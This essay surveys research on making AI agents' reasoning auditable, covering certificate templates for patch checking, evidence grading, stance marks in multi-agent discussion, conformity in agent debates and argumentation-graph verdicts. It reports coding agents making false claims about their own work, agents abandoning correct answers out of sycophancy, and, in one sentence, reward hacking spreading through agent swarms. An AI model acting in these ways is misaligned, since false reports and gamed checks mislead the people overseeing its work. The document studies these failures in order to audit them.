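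Agents can also get better results without producing much more text. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made agents trace code by hand at four stages of fixing a fault. On 731 tasks, the share of faults fixed rose by 6.3 to 10.5 percentage points across three models. Token use rose by 6% and 15% with two of the models and fell by 14% with the third. Their system also divides the work among separate agents and maps which functions call which, so the gain isn't due to tracing alone.

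The template probably helps both by making the model do extra work and by directing that work toward particular evidence. The Meta results can't show how much of the gain would have come from simply telling the model to keep looking.

### Right answers and sound certificates

Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, because judging each step would have required experts. They acknowledge that an agent can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure auditability. They say they designed the certificates to be easier to check by hand than a full log of the agent's actions. It's plausible that the certificates are easier to check, but they didn't test this.

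Coding agents, too, often reach right answers despite making false claims along the way. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 400 coding-agent runs and estimated that at least 9.6% of the agents' checkable claims about their tasks were false. Of the 212 runs that passed the tests, 96.7% contained at least one claim that the study's automated checker judged false. In some of these runs the agent later corrected itself, and in others the patch didn't depend on the claim.

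A more direct measure would grade the evidence in the certificates. *Build-and-Find* (2026) does something similar for questions about code. Its auditor takes a sample of correct answers, opens the files each one cites, and records whether they support the answer fully, partly or not at all.

### How a completed template can still be wrong

The template is only text in a prompt, and no program checks the entries. Ugare and Chandra say it ensures that an agent can't skip cases or make unsupported claims. But when they analyzed the errors Opus made on the 200 patches, they found three main kinds, and each can occur even when every field is filled in.

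In **incomplete tracing**, the agent assumes what a function does without following the code. In the Django example, it could have written a complete but false entry saying that the test passes with Patch 1 "because `format` turns 476 into 0476, and the last two digits are 76".

In one of the code questions, the agent had to say whether a program needed a check for a missing folder. It traced five functions, found that the folder's name could be empty, and concluded that the program needed the check. It had missed that later code already handled an empty name. The detailed trace makes the wrong answer look more convincing than a bare guess.

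Projects often rely on outside libraries whose source code the agent can't read. When a template field requires evidence about a library function, the agent can't find any, so it guesses the function's behaviour from its name. The printed template makes this worse by allowing only "pass" or "fail" for each test. An "unknown" option would let the agent leave the question open.

**The agent dismisses a real difference as irrelevant.** It correctly describes how the two patches differ, then wrongly writes that the test result is the same. The grounds are true, but the warrant, that this kind of difference doesn't affect this test, is wrong. This should be the easiest of the three kinds of error to catch, because the difference is written in the certificate, where a reader can question it. To catch incomplete tracing, the reader has to notice a function that the certificate doesn't mention.

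Formal checks on individual steps can catch some of these errors. The programme of PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, describes a system by Sistla and colleagues that checks an agent's reasoning with program analysis tools. On 20 questions about whether programs were equivalent, the system caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgements.

### A program that admits the evidence

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stricter design that takes some decisions away from the model. The model chooses what to investigate and proposes records for the certificate. A fixed program admits or rejects each record, grades its evidence, and determines whether the certificate permits an answer.

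The program applies two rules to the certificate E, which is a set of records:

- **Step:** If the program admits a proposed record a, the certificate becomes E ∪ {a}. If it refuses, E stays the same and the model receives the reason.
- **Close:** If the model proposes a verdict v, the program returns it only when E meets all the requirements for v.

Each field in the certificate has one of four grades:

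1. Open: the field has no evidence.
2. Filled: the model has written something but has not cited a source that the program recognizes.
3. Cited: the entry names a file and line that exist.
4. Witnessed: the program has run the code and observed the result itself.

The program never deletes a record, so a field's grade can rise but not fall. After every step, the model receives the current certificate and a list of what is still missing, so it doesn't have to recover its earlier findings from a long transcript.

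Suppose the model must decide whether a patch will pass its tests. For each test in a sample, it must record an analysis with a citation and an outcome. Because "accept" is easy to assert, the model must also work out its least certain outcome again and account for the tests it didn't trace before giving that verdict. If it proposes "accept" after recording a failed test, the program rejects the verdict. If the model only writes that it reproduced a crash, the entry can't be rated higher than "cited".

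Anyone with the records and the project's files can recompute the decision without the model. He and colleagues took a sample of runs, discarded the order of the records, and rebuilt each certificate in 25 random orders. The program reached the same decision every time.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies a similar rule when judging whether an agent met a requirement. Any proposed verdict needs at least one verified piece of evidence, and a claim about "all" or "none" of a set needs evidence that covers the whole set. If the budget runs out before the system has this evidence, it records "unmet" and marks the evidence as missing, so a reader can distinguish a proven failure from an unfinished search.

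These rules still allow many false claims. The grade "cited" means only that the file and line exist. In the Django example, the model could cite the line where Patch 1 calls `format`, describe the wrong function, and still earn that grade. Such errors seem to be common. Among the false claims that Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand in the coding agents' reasoning, only 11.3% referred to a wrong or nonexistent object. More than half misstated what a real object did or was required to do.

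### Results of the stricter design

He and colleagues compared their system with a plain agent and with an agent that used the Meta template as a prompt. The agents had to predict whether patches would pass their tests without seeing a correct patch, which makes the task different from the one Ugare and Chandra used. Half of the patches in each collection were good, and a run that ended without a verdict counted as wrong. The table shows accuracy:

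| Model | Collection | Plain agent | Meta template | Agentic Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | DeepSWE | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5 | DeepSWE | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSWE | 47.5% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
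| Qwen3-Next-80B | SWE-bench-Live | 6.2% | 4.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DeepSWE | 2.5% | 3.5% | 31.7% |

The Meta template, used only as a prompt, did slightly worse than the plain agent on one collection and slightly better on the other. The new system scored highest in every row, but some of the gains mean little. On DeepSWE, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 still did no better than chance. Qwen gained mainly because it usually reached a verdict with the new system. For Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the test, He and colleagues claim no effect. The plain agent and the template also had only one run each, while the new system had three, so small differences may be due to chance.

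The clearest improvement was in rejecting bad patches. GLM-5's score for this on SWE-bench-Live rose from 0.256 to 0.543. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad patches it rejected with the share of its rejections that were right. Limiting the new system to as many turns as the plain agent had used left its score unchanged. This is the most direct control for extra work in any of these studies, and it suggests that extra turns don't explain the gain, though longer turns might. The control also applies only to this system, not to the Meta template.

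A further experiment with GLM-5 tested the effect of the program's persistent record separately from that of the new certificate and its rules. One version kept the exact wording of the Meta template, but the program stored the entries and showed the model what was missing. On 100 Java bugs, the researchers scored how high the first correct location appeared in the agent's list, with 1 meaning always first. The plain agent scored 0.323, and the agent given the template as a prompt scored 0.240. Adding the persistent record to the same template raised the score to 0.600, and the new certificate and rules raised it only to 0.665.

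The persistent record raised the score for rejecting bad patches only from 0.268 to 0.301, and the new certificate and rules raised it to 0.383. So keeping the findings in view helped the model search, but the stricter requirements did more to stop it from approving bad patches.

The "witnessed" grade offers much stronger evidence, but only when the program can run the code. He and colleagues had GLM-5 try to reproduce 475 possible crashes that automated tools had flagged. It reproduced 293, while an agent that could run code but had no certificate reproduced 253. It also cost less on average across the measured cases, which included possible resource leaks, at $3.66 per case against $8.83.

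The researchers then tested 142 faulty programs and their corrected versions. The system confirmed the fault in every faulty program and in none of the corrected ones, although the agent submitted attempts for 138 of the corrected programs. A failed attempt doesn't prove that code is safe, since another input might still make it crash. The crash check can also make mistakes. Two crash reports that the researchers forged would have passed it, though no agent in the experiments produced such a report.

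## Marking agreement and disagreement with other agents' claims

When several agents work on a problem, an auditor also needs to know whether each agent agrees with the others' claims. Ordinary prose often leaves this unclear. An agent may write "good point, but we should also consider the timing", which could be agreement, disagreement or a change of subject. A stance mark replaces such phrases with an explicit label on an identified claim.

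### Target, label and ground

A useful stance mark has a target, a label and a ground for the label. In the server example, agent A claimed that the software update caused the errors. Agent B's mark would have A's claim as its target, "disagree" as its label and, as its ground, F2, the log line that records the first error at 13:57.

A reader needs the target to tell whether B disputes the time of the update or the claim that it caused the errors. A program needs the label to list the disputed claims, and the technician has no reason to check the clock without the ground.

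Even a complete mark can be ambiguous, because "disagree" can mean that an agent thinks the claim is false, that the ground doesn't support it, or that the ground itself is wrong. The technician who found the slow clock disputed B's ground but had shown nothing about the update. If the technician could only mark "disagree" on B's claim, a reader might take that as support for A.

Agreement needs a ground too, because a bare "agree" doesn't show whether the agent has separate evidence. Suppose agent C agrees with B and also cites F2. The record now shows two agents against one, but B and C rely on the same clock, so both are wrong if it is slow. If C had cited a customer's complaint, timed by an outside mail provider, its agreement would have been separate evidence.

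Agents can lose a lot of information when they exchange verdicts without the facts behind them. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent the requirements of an order and another the specifications of a product, and asked whether the two matched. A formula that combined the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a final model that received the specifications themselves from a program was right in all 60.

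Two of the three models tested calculated the estimates exactly, so the estimates were not at fault. If a product has one of two equally likely connectors, an agent that sees only the order will correctly put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector the customer wanted, so another agent cannot learn anything about the order from that estimate. Chu and Shen designed the task so that neither agent had enough facts on its own, and the gap would be smaller in many real cases. But a label such as "disagree" contains even less information than a probability.

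### Dialogue games and agent languages

Philosophers and computer scientists formalized such exchanges long before language models existed. In a formal dialogue game, participants may make only certain moves, and rules determine which moves can answer which. Prakken (2006), in *Formal Systems for Persuasion Dialogue*, surveys games that use roughly these moves:

| Move | What the speaker does | Example |
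|---|---|---|
| claim p | Asserts p | A: The update caused the errors. |
| why p | Asks for a ground for p | B: Why do you think so? |
| p since q | Gives q as the ground for p | A: Because it finished at 14:02. |
| concede p | Accepts the other side's p | B: I accept that it finished at 14:02. |
| retract p | Withdraws its own p | A: I no longer claim that the update caused the errors. |

Many of these games give each participant a commitment store, a public list of the statements that the participant has to defend. The idea comes from Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the list, and retracting it removes it. A participant who is asked "why" typically has to supply a ground or retract, so a challenged claim can't stay on the list unsupported. A participant can be committed to a statement without believing it, so the store would look the same if A privately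 thought the update was harmless.

Agent communication languages had the more practical purpose of letting programs from different developers exchange messages. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin et al., 1994) describes one of them, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). A KQML message gives its type, such as "tell", "ask-if" or "deny", separately from its content, so a program can recognize a denial without understanding the content. The message can also name the earlier message it answers. But KQML has no standard field for giving reasons, so its denials are like stance marks without grounds.

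Computer scientists later defined the meaning of such message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, objected that nobody but the sender can check these. Defining meaning by public commitments avoids this problem and is also more useful for an audit.

### Deliberative Collective Intelligence

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, gives language models a larger set of moves in a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). Four agents run on the same model with different instructions. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer proposes ideas, the Challenger looks for weaknesses, and the Integrator combines the results. Each agent must label its moves with one or more of 14 typed acts:

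| Purpose | Acts |
|---|---|
| Define the problem | frame, clarify, reframe |
| Add ideas | propose, extend, spawn (open a side discussion) |
| Test ideas | ask, challenge |
| Combine ideas | bridge, synthesize, recall (bring back a side discussion's result) |
| Handle evidence and belief | ground, update |
| Decide | recommend |

The "challenge" act tests a weakness, an assumption or a consequence. "Ground" ties a point to evidence or to a constraint, and "update" revises the agent's own position. These three have much the same functions as "why", "since" and "retract" in a dialogue game. The list has no act for simple agreement, so an agent that agrees has to extend the idea, combine it with another or update its own view.

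A move also records its target, its purpose and the agent's confidence. In one example, the Challenger targets contribution 31, states that it is testing an assumption, and gives a confidence of 0.78. A program rejects moves that don't fit the format and prompts the agent to try again.

DCI's format requires a label and a target but has no field for evidence. Because "ground" is a separate act, a challenge and the record containing it are valid even if nobody ever supplies a ground.

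The agents begin a session by writing proposals privately, so that they don't influence each other at this stage. A program groups the proposals into at most five options, which the agents then support, challenge and revise. They score the finalists, and if no option wins clearly within two rounds, a fallback rule picks one.

Every session ends with a "decision packet" containing the chosen option, unresolved objections, next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision. It also includes a minority report, which records the dissenting positions with their reasons and confidence. The minority report is the most useful part for an auditor, because a final answer usually omits the rejected arguments. The fallback rule, rather than agreement, settled 51% of the sessions.

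### The test on 45 tasks

Prakash compared DCI with four simpler methods on 45 tasks, including software design, policy questions and five routine problems. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored each result from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. The criteria were completeness, quality of reasoning, risks, trade-offs and practical usefulness. On a sample of 20 results, two models from other companies also ranked DCI above unstructured debate.

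| Method | All 45 tasks | Hidden-profile tasks | Routine tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four agents, judge picks one answer | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| One agent, best of several attempts | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.54. Including the routine tasks reduced the difference to 0.49 points, which could be due to chance. Overall, DCI scored 0.60 points lower than a single agent and used about 62 times as many tokens. It beat the single agent only on hidden-profile tasks, where the answer depends on combining information from several perspectives, and there were only five of those.

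The typed acts had no measurable effect of their own. A version of DCI whose agents wrote free-form messages scored 8.32, slightly higher than the full system. The comparison is rough, because this version ran on 25 tasks and the full system's average covers all 45. Still, the results give no reason to credit the typed acts with DCI's advantage over debate, which could equally have come from the private proposals, the rounds of revision or the much larger amount of text.

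DCI produced a minority report in 98% of sessions, and the other methods produced none. Prakash considers these reports the main reason to accept DCI's cost. But a report in nearly every session is weak evidence of real dissent, especially since agents in the logs invented tensions on routine problems. The single agent also named more risks than DCI (10.5 per task against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8), without marking agreement or disagreement.

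Nobody counted errors in this test, and most of the tasks have no single right answer. A score for completeness and usefulness doesn't show whether the Challenger caught false claims. Prakash warns that when the agents lack the relevant knowledge, an orderly procedure may make a wrong decision look more trustworthy than it is.

### Conformity among agents

Four "agree" marks are good support for a claim if the agents make their mistakes independently, but weaker support if they tend to make the same ones. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same errors, they will together miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Agents in a discussion often run on the same model and read each other's answers before giving their own, so their mistakes may not be independent.

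*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily, in debates between two or three agents. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B and answered multiple-choice questions over five rounds. The researchers looked at debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent had the right answer, and counted how often the agents did not all agree on that answer by the end.

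The failure rate on common-sense questions was 86% with two Llama agents and 49% with three. Across all the debates without a judge, it ranged from 27% to 86%. Failures include debates that were still divided at the end, so the agents did not always settle on a wrong answer.

GPT-5-mini also rated how much each agent merely echoed the others. Agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902 across the settings. The two measures overlap somewhat because the rater could see the agents changing their answers.

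Instructions to be more or less agreeable made little difference to accuracy when both agents used the same model. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions of the instructions, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", and tried every combination. For two Qwen agents, accuracy on the common-sense questions stayed between 82.0% and 83.9% and was lowest when both were peacemakers. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%.

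Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested larger groups of smaller models. Ten identical agents answered difficult questions over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, confidence figures and shortened reasons before revising its own. In the comparison condition, the ten agents had the same chances to revise but saw only their own earlier answers. The group's final answer was the most common one. The table shows how many agents gave that answer and how often it was right:

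| Questions | Model | Agreement, working alone | Agreement, after debate | Accuracy, working alone | Accuracy, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Science and logic | Ministral-3-8B | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
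| Science and logic | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate increased agreement in four of the six rows and reduced accuracy in all of them, though Llama's losses could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Someone who knew only that nine in ten Qwen agents agreed on a science answer after debate would have been more confident in it than in an answer from agents working alone, even though it was less likely to be correct.

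The groups often had the right answer and discarded it. On the maths questions, at least one Ministral agent gave the right answer in 53% of cases, but the group chose it in only 20.7%. A Ministral agent that was right in one round abandoned its answer 70% of the time after reading the others. On the science questions, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That figure includes cases where the most common answer was right, so it measures conformity rather than error.

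These agents already had each other's reasons, and having them didn't protect the agents. Qwen even scored higher on the maths questions when the other agents' reasons came from unrelated problems, at 63.2% against 58.8%. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may judge other agents' arguments better. The reasons were also short, unchecked prose, and a claim-and-ground format could require more than that.

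Clearly rejecting a bad example may not stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and that rejecting the cheat gave little protection.

### Facts lost on the way to consensus

Agents may also reach agreement by dropping the facts that made the question difficult. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Deliberative Illusion*, using 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split each background text into single facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents then discussed the question for three rounds.

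Before the discussion, the agents' answers together contained nearly all the critical facts. Afterwards, 22% to 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could read each other's answers. The number of rounds doesn't fully explain the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents wrote three rounds of answers to the news questions without reading each other's, 19.2% of the critical facts disappeared, compared with 67.8% when every agent read all the others' answers.

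The human checks only moderately support the labels. In 77% of cases, annotators agreed with GPT-5 about which facts were critical, and they also agreed moderately with each other. Some loss is harmless because any summary leaves things out, and a fact can influence an answer without appearing in it.

But some of the missing facts probably mattered. GPT-5 judged that by the third round, the facts remaining anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture of 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. In another test, groups misjudged 19.2% of dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. Lost facts may not be the only cause of these errors, since the agents also influence each other's positions.

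When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, more of them kept their positions, but they still stopped mentioning facts at about the same rate. A record could therefore show agents disagreeing to the end even though they had stopped mentioning most of what they disagreed about.

Mixing models didn't clearly help groups retain facts. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for groups of different GPT models. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity slows the loss. However, in fully connected groups containing only one of the three models, they kept 32%, 65% and 72% respectively, an average of 56%. So most of the difference may come from including models that drop fewer facts.

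Losing facts also makes it easier for misinformation to spread. The researchers gave one agent in each group some misinformation about a news story and an opposing position. In groups where all agents could read one another, 58.9% of the final results contained the misinformation. GPT-4.1 had recognized every false item when given the whole article, but each agent in the discussion had only part of it. The agents needed a way to look up the source of a claim, but they didn't have one in the discussion.

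A shared list of claims and grounds could keep facts available after the agents stop repeating them. Wan and colleagues suggested such a list but did not test it. The persistent record in He and colleagues' system helped a single agent find faulty code, so a shared list could plausibly help a group.

Measuring agreement claim by claim gives a better picture than comparing final verdicts. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, split agents' statements into single claims and score each pair of claims from different agents as

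m(c, d) = R(c, d) × (1 − |σ(c) − σ(d)|)

Here R measures how closely the two claims correspond, and the program sets it to 0 if it is below 0.75. The stance scores σ give each agent's position on its claim. Two agents therefore get a low score if they both conclude "no" for unrelated reasons, or if they discuss the same fact but take opposite views of it.

Jiang and colleagues used this measure on groups of five agents discussing 40 news cases. Repeatedly pooling everyone's contributions led to more shared claims, but a narrower range of claims, than passing contributions from one agent to the next. Adding the rules of four established discussion methods made the agents introduce more claims, but fewer of those claims lasted into later rounds.

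### Requiring a ground for each mark

An instruction to cite evidence does make agents cite more of it, but it doesn't make them challenge each other more. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, measured the two separately. Three agents, each with a role such as farmer or conservationist and its own collection of documents, discussed public questions for ten rounds. They followed one of three rules:

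- **No rule:** the agents simply replied.
- **Light rule:** they had to answer the question, give one or two pieces of evidence, and respond to the others if necessary.
- **Structured rule:** they had to list supporting points, threats, conflicts and chances to cooperate from the discussion, then reply briefly and preferably cite their documents.

The table shows the share of replies that used evidence and the share that opposed the previous speaker:

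| Topic | Measure | No rule | Light rule | Structured rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Evidence | 10% | 28% | 20% |
| Land use | Rebuttal | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Education | Evidence | 16% | 30% | 20% |
| Education | Rebuttal | 15% | 13% | 7% |

The light rule roughly doubled or tripled the use of evidence and barely changed rebuttal. The structured rule raised it less and lowered rebuttal, although Bo and colleagues write that rebuttal was higher with both rules. Asking the agents to sort the discussion into categories, including chances to cooperate, may have led them to summarize instead of rebut.

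Agents rebutted each other more when the instructions put more weight on each agent's role. In the land discussions without a rule, rebuttal rose from 28% to 45%, while the use of evidence fell from 10% to 5%. With the light rule and the same emphasis on roles, agents rebutted each other in 45% of replies and used evidence in 28%. A designer who wants agents to back their disagreement with evidence apparently has to ask for both.

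The measure of evidence is crude because it counted any reply that contained key phrases from the agent's documents, whether or not they supported the point. Nobody checked whether the rebuttals were right. The experiment shows that instructions can get agents to fill in the fields of a stance mark, but not that the marks expose errors.

### Counting repeated evidence once

Agents can repeat the same evidence in those fields. If three agents cite the 13:57 log line, a careless reader or program may count it as three reasons against the update. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for simulating debates that is designed to prevent this. It keeps an agent's stance outside the language model, where a program calculates it from a list of arguments.

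For each new message, a language model extracts the separate arguments and marks each as for or against the proposition under debate. Either the model or a trained classifier then rates each argument's strength from 0 to 1. If an argument closely resembles one on the same side that is already in the list, only the stronger of the two stays active. The program archives the other, so an auditor can still read it. It then calculates the stance S:

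L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

The sum covers the active arguments. For each one, p is +1 if it favours the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and s is its strength. The factor γ controls how much the argument counts, and has one value for arguments an agent starts with and another for those it hears later. S runs from −1 for full opposition to +1 for full support.

Suppose γ is 0.4 and an agent with no starting arguments hears one argument in favour, with a strength of 0.9. Its stance moves from 0 to 0.15. If the program counted the same argument three times, the stance would rise to 0.43, and if it counted it five times, to 0.65, although the agent had learned nothing new.

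Yang and colleagues repeated equivalent evidence three and five times, and the stance did not change with the repetition filter on. This confirms that the mechanism works in a controlled case, but it doesn't show how reliably the system recognizes repetition when people or models rephrase an argument. When they replayed natural dialogue, turning the filter off slightly reduced the error in the predicted stances. People may well give some weight to repetition, but that doesn't justify an auditor doing the same.

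The filter compares the wording of arguments, not their sources. "The first error came at 13:57" and "the alarm went off before the update finished" could count as separate arguments even if both times came from the same slow clock. Conversely, two independent reports of the same thing in similar words would count as one. A claim-and-ground format could help, since a program could compare the grounds that the agents name. The program would still need information showing that two records depend on the same clock.

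The strength score doesn't measure truth either. The classifier learned from people's ratings of argument quality, so a clear argument based on an incorrect time can score well. To check the time itself, a reader has to go back to the log and the clock, which a later section covers.

Belief Engine makes changes of stance traceable. The program calculates the stance and passes it to the language model as an instruction, so the list of arguments shows exactly which ones changed the stance and by how much. An ordinary agent that changes its label from "disagree" to "agree" can only give its own explanation for the change. But Yang and colleagues point out that the trace results from their rule for calculating the stance, and doesn't show how a model would form a view without that rule.

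The system can also flag changes that the evidence doesn't explain. The researchers applied it to 2,495 records of people's opinions before and after online discussions. Of those who changed their minds, 542 moved in the direction of the arguments they had received and 400 moved against it. Those 400 may have reacted to the speaker or to something the system failed to extract. In a group of agents, an auditor would do well to start with marks that changed without a new argument.

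Agents using Belief Engine also ended their debates with closer positions. On a scale where 2 means opposite extremes, the final gap between two opponents was 0.53, compared with 1.12 for agents that reconsidered their position after each message and 1.02 for agents that could also retrieve earlier arguments. Yang and colleagues say that a smaller gap doesn't imply better reasoning, and the experiments on conformity are a good reason to take this caveat seriously.

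### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies ran the same agents with and without stance marks and counted the errors the agents found. Prakash's version of DCI without typed acts comes closest, but a model scored its results for general quality. A direct test would use material with known errors, some planted and some natural, and give every group of agents the same number of tokens. One group would discuss the material in free-form prose, another would add labels and targets, and a third would also have to name a ground for every label.

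The score would have to include correct claims that the agents wrongly disputed, because an agent that must label every claim could find more errors just by disagreeing more often. Premise links similarly led some checkers to reject correct steps. It would also matter whether the agents marked each other's claims before or after seeing the other marks, because seeing those marks can influence their own.

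## Computing a verdict from support and attack marks

After agents have marked one another's claims, some systems decide whether to accept the main claim by giving every argument a number and calculating the verdict with a fixed formula. Anyone who has the numbers can repeat the calculation. Counting the marks instead would reward repetition, and a verdict from another model would be as hard to check as free-form reasoning.

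### From marks to a graph

The marks form a graph in which each argument is a point and each mark is an arrow to the argument it concerns. An "agree" mark is a supporting arrow, a "disagree" mark is an attacking arrow, and any argument can receive both kinds.

In the server example, agent B claims that the update did not cause the errors. Suppose this claim has three arguments attached to it, each with a strength from 0 to 1:

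- **Supporter, 0.8:** the first error came at 13:57, before the update finished.
- **Supporter, 0.5:** another server received the same update and had no errors.
- **Attacker, 0.6:** the update and the first error came within minutes of each other.

If the agents wrote ordinary prose, a program has to work out which claims support or attack each other. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) does this for risk reports written by teams of agents. A model splits the text into claims, and a classifier labels pairs of claims as support, attack or neither. On short test texts, the classifier found only about 70% of the attacks. Explicit stance marks remove this source of error, though an agent can still choose the wrong label.

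### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, build such a graph for a single claim. Their system, ArgLLM, works in four stages:

1. **Generate.** A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no valid one. A deeper version does the same for each of those arguments.
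2. **Score.** The model rates each argument from 0% to 100% for how convincing and accurate it is. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate.
3. **Aggregate.** A fixed formula combines the scores, starting with the arguments furthest from the claim.
4. **Decide.** The system labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

The language model does the first two stages, and the last two are arithmetic. Gorur, Rago and Toni extend the method to several agents, which may disagree about a claim and each provide their own evidence as a graph.

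### The DF-QuAD rule

The formula is called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the strengths on each side:

V = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments gets 0. If the claim starts at v₀, and S and A are the combined strengths of its supporters and attackers, its final strength is:

- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A
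- v₀ − v₀(A − S) if A is larger

The claim therefore moves towards 1 or 0, and the gap between the two sides determines how much of the remaining distance it covers.

In the server example, the supporters combine to 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. The attacker has 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. A claim that starts at 0.5 therefore ends at 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65, and the program accepts it.

The technician then finds that the clock is slow, so the first supporter must be removed. The attacker stays, because the corrected time is also within minutes of the update.

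| Arguments | Supporters combined | Attacker | Final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Accept |
| Without the 0.8 supporter | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Reject |

Correcting one false ground reversed the verdict, and the record shows how. But a score of 0.45 is weak support for the opposite conclusion, that the update did cause the errors. A third verdict of "uncertain" would help. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) labels a claim false if its score is up to one third, true if it is two thirds or higher, and uncertain in between. By that standard, B's claim was uncertain both before and after the correction.

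Instead of deleting the supporter, the technician could add the finding about the clock as an attacker on it. With a strength of 1, this attacker would reduce the supporter from 0.8 to 0, and the claim would again end at 0.45, but the record would also contain the reason for the change. Similarly, in Cakar and Kristensson's system, the user supplies a list of facts, and the program adds them as points that can attack claims but that nothing can attack. The program then looks for sets of claims that don't attack one another and that counter every attack from outside, rather than calculating strengths.

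DF-QuAD counts every argument as separate evidence, so two supporters that relied on the same slow clock would both strengthen the claim.

### Removing one argument at a time

An auditor can also use a graph to find which arguments the verdict depended on. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this for groups of agents. Each agent proposes an answer. The agents then write arguments for and against the answers, criticize those arguments and reply to the criticism. Each answer gets its own graph, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. The system leaves out an argument if its wording is too close to one already in the graph, but like Belief Engine's filter, this check doesn't detect whether arguments share a source.

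To measure the influence of an argument x on an answer m, the program deletes the arrow from x, recalculates everything above it, and takes the difference:

Δ(x) = strength of m with x − strength of m without x

A positive result means that x helped the answer. The program can also list each deletion that would, on its own, have made another answer win. In one worked example, an answer starts at 0.55 and a rival at 0.72. The arguments raise the answer to 0.71 and lower the rival to 0.69, so the answer wins by only 0.02, a result Jin and colleagues class as fragile.

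*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) includes a case in which two arguments together decided the verdict. The task was to predict whether the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won a public debate. The system gave that side's claim a strength of 0.526 and correctly predicted that it had won. The two arguments were rebuttals that weakened attacks on the claim. Setting their links to zero lowered the claim's strength to 0.492 and made the prediction wrong.

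Deleting arguments one at a time can miss a claim's dependence on several of them together. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporters, each with a strength of 0.8, and an attacker with a strength of 0.6. The claim still reaches 0.6 after removing either one of the supporters, so neither looks necessary, but removing both lowers it to 0.2. If both supporters rely on the same false ground, the auditor has to remove them together.

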